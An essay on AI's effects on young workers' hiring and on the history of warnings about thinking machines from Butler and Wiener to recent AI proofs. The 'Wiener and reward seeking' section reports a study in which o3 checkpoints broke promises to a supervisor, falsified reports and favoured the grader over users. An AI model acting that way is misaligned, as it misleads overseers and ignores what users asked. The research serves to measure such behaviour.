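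The seven clerks came back because insurance got cheaper, so it matters whether AI will lower prices. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise productivity over the next three years and to moderately reduce employment, but they did not expect their selling prices to fall much. If they are right, customers will have little reason to buy more, and few workers will be rehired this way.

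### The evidence in 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP. It follows the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a large language model could do or speed up.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers therefore had 19 per cent fewer jobs in the exposed occupations than if employment there had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. Firms were hiring fewer young people into exposed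 jobs, not dismissing more of them.

People already in the job are now fairly safe while newcomers struggle to get in, the reverse of what happened with telephone operators, when newcomers found other work and the women already in the job suffered. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge that comes with experience, and that textbook knowledge is most of what a graduate has to offer. This could also become a problem for firms, since their future experienced staff can only come from today's juniors.

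Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, which leaves open whether AI is the cause. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap between them is wider in ADP's data than in national surveys. The biggest difficulty is that exposed jobs are largely graduate jobs, so an effect of AI looks much like a bad job market for graduates. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but the difference shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is too small to rule out chance.

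The evidence that AI is causing job losses is still better than the evidence Time magazine had for automation in 1961. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms, which counts against the obvious rival explanation, higher interest rates. Using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude, the researchers also found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the AI, but showed no similar pattern where they mostly use it for help with their own work. A general slump would be expected to affect both kinds of occupation alike.

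The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. Such an early start is hard to attribute to AI, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022.

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published a more dramatic number with the group RAISE US. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the report projected white-collar employment forward in a straight line from its 2005 to 2019 growth and found 1.5 million fewer jobs than projected. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The projection measures a shortfall but can't identify its cause. The report mentions high interest rates and the end of the pandemic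 hiring boom as other possible reasons, and the size of the gap depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued.

A week later, Irwin (2026) reported in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services had led a jump in vacancies in October. The job openings rate reached 4.6 per cent, up from 4 per cent in December 2025. This figure covers only one month, and hiring held steady. Job advertisements have also become a less reliable guide to hiring, because AI makes it easy for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

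In *Generative AI*, a study for the Banque de France and the business school HEC, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined French hiring records from January 2019 to March 2026. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen since November 2022 by 28.3 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 per cent in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) adds that the difference shrinks with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at about 75,000 permanent hires a year.

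But young people in exposed jobs were also leaving them less often. Departures fell by 23 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in the least exposed jobs. This left firms with fewer places to fill, which may explain some of the drop in hiring. The study also found no clear difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This is evidence against large job losses so far, although early adopters may be successful firms that would have grown faster without AI.

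Canada's official statistics give even less cause for alarm. Between November 2022 and December 2025, employment there grew both in occupations exposed to AI and in those that were not. Growth was weaker for younger employees, as in the other countries, but also for less educated employees, which one would not expect if AI were mainly taking over graduates' office work. Overall growth could still hide losses in particular jobs.

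Together, these studies make it very unlikely that AI had caused mass unemployment by mid-2026, and fairly likely that it had affected the hiring of young people in exposed jobs, though the size of that effect is uncertain. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) also considers the net effect on jobs uncertain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026). This evidence can't establish how more capable AI will affect employment.

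### Workers and horses

The insurance company recovered because people did the new work. If software can both process claims and investigate fraud, the last 23 jobs never appear. Lewis (2016), who was "relatively relaxed about robots", was answering readers who had raised a similar worry that workers may have nowhere to go if machines advance in every sector at once.

In 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief expected people to lose their place as the most important factor of production, just as horses lost theirs on farms when tractors arrived. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Smith (2016), in *Don't Assume Robots Will Be Our Future Co-Workers*, calls Leontief's comparison the extreme version of the fear about robots.

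Predictions of the horse's decline also failed for a long time. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015) that the number of American horses grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, in the age of the railway and the telegraph. Trains brought more goods to town, and horses hauled them from the station. Someone in 1900 could have collected many failed predictions of the horse's decline, but they would have been useless as a guide to the next 60 years, when the engine became able to do the tasks that earlier machines had left to horses.

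Most economists reply that people can do far more kinds of work than horses, and that automating part of a job makes the rest of it more valuable. David Autor's example in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) is the bank teller. The number of American tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although cash machines had seemed certain to eliminate the job. Each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more time advising customers and selling services.

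Suppose a job consists of ten equal parts and AI does nine of them instantly for free. A worker who does only the tenth part can then finish ten times as many jobs. If lower prices lead customers to buy ten times as much, the employer needs as many workers as before. If they buy only twice as much, it needs a fifth as many. If AI can do the tenth part too, the employer needs no workers, however much customers buy. Job losses can also come later, as they did for bank tellers, whose number has fallen by about a third since 2010 as customers moved to banking on their phones.

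Some economists go further and argue that people would have work even if AI were better at everything. Computing power is limited, so firms would use it where it earns most and leave other tasks to people. That reasoning is sound, but the work might not pay a decent wage. In 1950 there was probably still useful work for horses, but it wasn't worth enough to cover the cost of their feed.

For Leontief's comparison to hold, AI would have to learn new tasks about as fast as they appear, and do them for less than a person can live on. Customers and the law would also have to accept machines in jobs such as nursing and teaching. For the economists to be right, some necessary tasks must stay with people, demand for them must grow enough to employ millions, and workers must be able to move into them. Governments can influence these conditions. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling,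 an adviser to three presidents, to use the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling puts full employment ahead of cash payments, whereas *The Triple Revolution* did not.

Acemoglu is sceptical for a different reason, which is that he expects much smaller productivity gains from AI than Brynjolfsson does (Fortune, 2026). Smaller gains would make workers less likely to become obsolete as horses did, but they can still hurt workers. Software that is only slightly cheaper than a clerk still replaces the clerk, and it lowers prices too little to create much new demand.

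The age of the workers affected may be the best early sign of which side is right. If AI complements experience, the employment gap should remain concentrated among early-career workers, but if AI is learning the remaining tasks too, the gap should spread to more experienced workers. So far it has remained concentrated among early-career workers, and in the ADP data employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed occupations had grown by about 10 per cent since late 2022.

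## Early warnings about robots and thinking machines

In June 2023, Anslow published the essay *The Original AI Doomer: Dr. Norbert Wiener* on Pessimists Archive. Wiener, who taught at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Anslow concluded that Wiener's prophecies, like those Samuel Butler made a century earlier, "didn't come true". Both men's texts are short enough to check his conclusion against what they predicted.

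Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, published his warning in June 1863 as a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He wrote that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants. People drove this development by building whatever served them best, and they kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves. Butler predicted that this power would do for machines what intellect had done for people, and that "in the course of ages" people would become the inferior race. He expected machines to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would need people to repair and reproduce them. He ended by demanding the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people's servitude to machines had already begun.

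Butler's letter is at least partly a joke (he imagines the courtship of steam engines). Its forecast is about "ages" and has no date, so it can't have failed by 2023. But Butler had no idea how a steam engine might come to think, so his letter is poor evidence that one ever would.

### What Wiener wrote in 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) brought up Butler to criticise the people who had dismissed him. Anslow incorrectly writes that Wiener began by noting that Butler's predictions had not come to pass, but he is right that Wiener then claimed things had changed. Wiener wrote that Butler's machines had only power, while those of 1960 also had some degree of thinking and communication, and he gave reasons why this was dangerous.

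The first was learning. A simple game-playing program gives fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, then picks the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews finished games and changes the weights to fit the ones it won. If it starts by valuing pieces far above mobility and keeps losing, it may come to sacrifice pieces in positions where its programmer never would. Wiener's example was IBM's checkers (draughts) program, which after 10 to 20 hours of play could beat its programmer.

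The speed of machines made this problem worse. Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but thought they might do so long after it had finished its task. Until then, they might not realize that something was going wrong and that they needed to switch it off.

Wiener also worried that machines would pursue exactly the goal they were given. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wanted. A machine that had learned war from war games could win by the games' scoring and still lose the country, if that scoring didn't match what the country wanted. People therefore had to be sure that the purpose they gave a machine was what they really wanted, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Someone would stop a slow machine with a badly chosen goal, but he feared a fast one that had taught itself methods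 its owner didn't understand.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied to Wiener in Science that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Anslow quotes part of this reply, but not the opening of Wiener's paper, which had already rejected the claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in.

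Samuel's reply doesn't remove the danger. The bottle factory ruins its owner even though it has no will and everything it does comes from what he put in, including the instruction to maximise output. Samuel could be right about where a machine's goals come from while Wiener was also right about what might follow.

Samuel seems to have believed his own reassurances, although he worked for IBM, which sold computers, and so had an interest in calming people down. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, a reprint of Anslow's essay, shows a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts assure readers that electronic brains are no threat. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and he held the same view in 1981, some 15 years after leaving IBM. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commented on an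 older paper by Wiener and called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". He also thought Wiener had been too complacent in 1952, when Wiener believed computers would always be far simpler than the brain.

### Forecasts and warnings

Some of Wiener's forecasts failed. According to an old news story reposted by the blog Afflictor, he gave robot factories "10 or 20 years to come into their own", barring war or political upheaval. Samuel remarked in 1981 that the automatic factory Wiener imagined still didn't fully exist. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener also expected an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for purely repetitive factory labour. Machines took over much of that work, as he predicted, but over many decades, far more slowly than he expected.

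Wiener's 1960 paper contains only one dated forecast, that machines would play master-level chess in 10 to 25 years. He credited it to friends and declined to endorse it because he was not a chess expert. The forecast came true after 23 years, when a machine called Belle earned the rank of master in the United States in 1983.

Most of his other statements are conditional. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said there was a definite danger of machines getting the upper hand "if we don't take a realistic attitude", and blamed intellectual laziness. In a 1949 draft for the New York Times, he wrote that people could be humble and live well with the machines' help, "or we can be arrogant and die". Anslow quotes that line in full but omits the condition from the warning about war machines, which makes it look more like a forecast.

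Wiener's warning was conditional, so it would be wrong if its conditions held and the harm still didn't follow. In 1960 those conditions barely held. Wiener had identified a real possibility but overrated his best example of it, Arthur Samuel's checkers program. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program "never lived up to the billing that it received", and its fame misled researchers into thinking checkers was a solved game.

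### Wiener and reward seeking

Developers now train many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score stands in for what the developers want, and where the two differ, the score is what Wiener called a "colourful imitation" of their purpose. Reward seeking is a model's tendency to pursue a high score from its grader instead of what its users or developers want. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

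Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They trained one copy of a version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They trained another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.

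Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task it could complete only by using that tool. With a late version of o3, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an early version the figures were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A second test, which pressured the models to falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

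The late version broke its promise at close to this 87 per cent rate before it had seen any of the documents. It was already usually dishonest on this task, and it mostly stopped being dishonest when it believed the grader wanted honesty.

Later versions might simply be better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to everyone. To check, Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law over trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while their choices between the other parties changed much less. The trend was strong in two of the four main coding tests and mixed in the others.

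A reward-seeking model differs from the bottle factory, which obeys its owner too literally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the researchers' shorter account, gives a hand-picked example in which a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray piece of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones. The model understood the request but answered 4 for the sake of the score.

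The experiment is good evidence that Wiener's problem of the wrong purpose can arise in ordinary training. It doesn't show that machines will dominate anyone, and it used unreleased versions of a model without the usual safety training. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably fix the problem, because it may only teach a model what graders reward in particular situations.

### Samuel and the coloured plane

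Samuel's slogan can also be tested now. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that it takes between four and seven colours to colour every point of an infinite flat surface so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with a network of 1,581 points that needs at least five.

In 2026 an OpenAI model proved that five colours aren't enough either. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, at first assumed that it had searched cleverly for a bigger network. Instead it had used a different approach, with two steps:

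1. If any valid colouring with five colours exists, then one exists that is "weakly measurable", which roughly means that its colour regions are regular enough for mathematicians to work with their areas.
2. No weakly measurable colouring with five colours exists.

Therefore no valid colouring with five colours exists. Measurable colourings weren't a new idea, and Kenneth Falconer had already proved that they need at least five colours. According to Gasarch, the new part was using a weaker version of the idea to reach a conclusion about every colouring.

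People supplied the mathematical literature, the training method and the problem, as Samuel could point out, but nobody supplied the proof or a procedure known to lead to it. If his slogan means only that a machine's output results partly from what people gave it, it still holds, but it applies equally to a student whose teachers supplied the textbooks. Samuel rejected that comparison because he thought it absurd to regard human action as mechanical. If the slogan means that programmers specify in advance what a machine will do, it fairly described most software in 1960 but is false of this model.

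### Two readings of a long record

Anslow reads the warnings from Butler to the present as a run of false alarms. This reading has some merit. Wiener thought the age of automatic factories was imminent, and a warning repeated for 75 years without a deadline is very hard to prove wrong. Samuel's 1981 verdict was also reasonable at the time, because computers then did little that their programmers hadn't spelled out.

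The other reading is that Wiener described a problem that couldn't appear until machines were capable enough. A checkers program, for example, can't break a promise to please its grader. On this reading, the absence of the problem in the decades after 1960 is only weak evidence against his warning. The results on reward seeking favour this view of his warning about goals, but they don't support his timetable for factories or show whether people can correct the problem in time.

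Wiener's warning is also quite unlike the robot scares in the popular press. In 1932 newspapers reported that a robot called Alpha had shot its inventor, Harry May. In one version, the machine raised its arm and fired at him. More probably, the pistol, a prop in May's stage act, went off too early and burned his hand. Alpha was a showpiece that couldn't learn and had no goal that could be set wrongly, so the accident showed only the dangers of pistols and faulty mechanisms. Debunking the story doesn't weaken Wiener's warning, because he had explained how the danger he described would arise.

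By the 1950s newspapers were calling computers "electronic brains", and some of the alarm came from the people who built them. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage, and referred to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had developed his letter. Magazines also drew on older stories. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, opened a feature for Fortune with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein. Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice too, to make the point that the boy couldn't stop the broom in time. Headlines make it easy to confuse stories like these with the arguments they illustrate.

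### The computer proof of 1976

Anslow's post *The 1st Time Machines Mogged Mathematicians* ("mogged" is slang for "outclassed") is about the 1976 computer proof. It appeared on Pessimists Archive on 12 October 2026, soon after OpenAI released its model's solutions to a large batch of open problems.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must have different colours. Theirs was the first major proof to rely on a computer, according to Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*. They supposed that some map needed five colours and considered the smallest such map. Working largely by hand, they showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The computer then checked, for each arrangement, that any map containing it could be reduced to a smaller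 map whose four-colouring would yield one for the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest without one, so the original has one too, which is a contradiction.

The computer took more than a thousand hours to do work that no one could repeat by hand, and some mathematicians doubted that the result was a proof. That part of the alarm proved false when later proofs and a full computer verification confirmed the theorem. Mathematicians still want to understand why it is true. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) describes a new proof that gave mathematicians fresh insights into networks, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Has Haunted Mathematicians for Decades* (2026) reports that some experts still hope for a short one.

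Samuel's account of machines fits Appel and Haken's 1976 proof fairly well. People had the idea and specified the cases, and the computer checked them. However, Appel and Haken recalled that a program they used while developing the proof sometimes combined their tricks more cleverly than they would have. De Grey's 2018 network belongs to the same tradition of large searches. OpenAI's model found the argument itself, and its proof has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That check is a reason to trust the result, although mathematicians distrusted the computer's part in the 1976 proof.

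The debate is therefore now about what mathematicians are for. *The four-colour theorem was only the start* (Lemire, 2026) discusses an open letter in which influential mathematicians objected to OpenAI's conduct, mainly because they see mathematics as a community that trains young people. Lemire wonders whether a very smart 17-year-old would still choose to study it. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) recounts that by late November Anthropic had also settled a problem that theorists had seen for nearly half a century as practice for the biggest one in computer science. A 17-year-old in 1976 had less reason to hesitate, because Appel and Haken had to work out why nearly 2,000 arrangements were the ones that mattered before the computer could check them.
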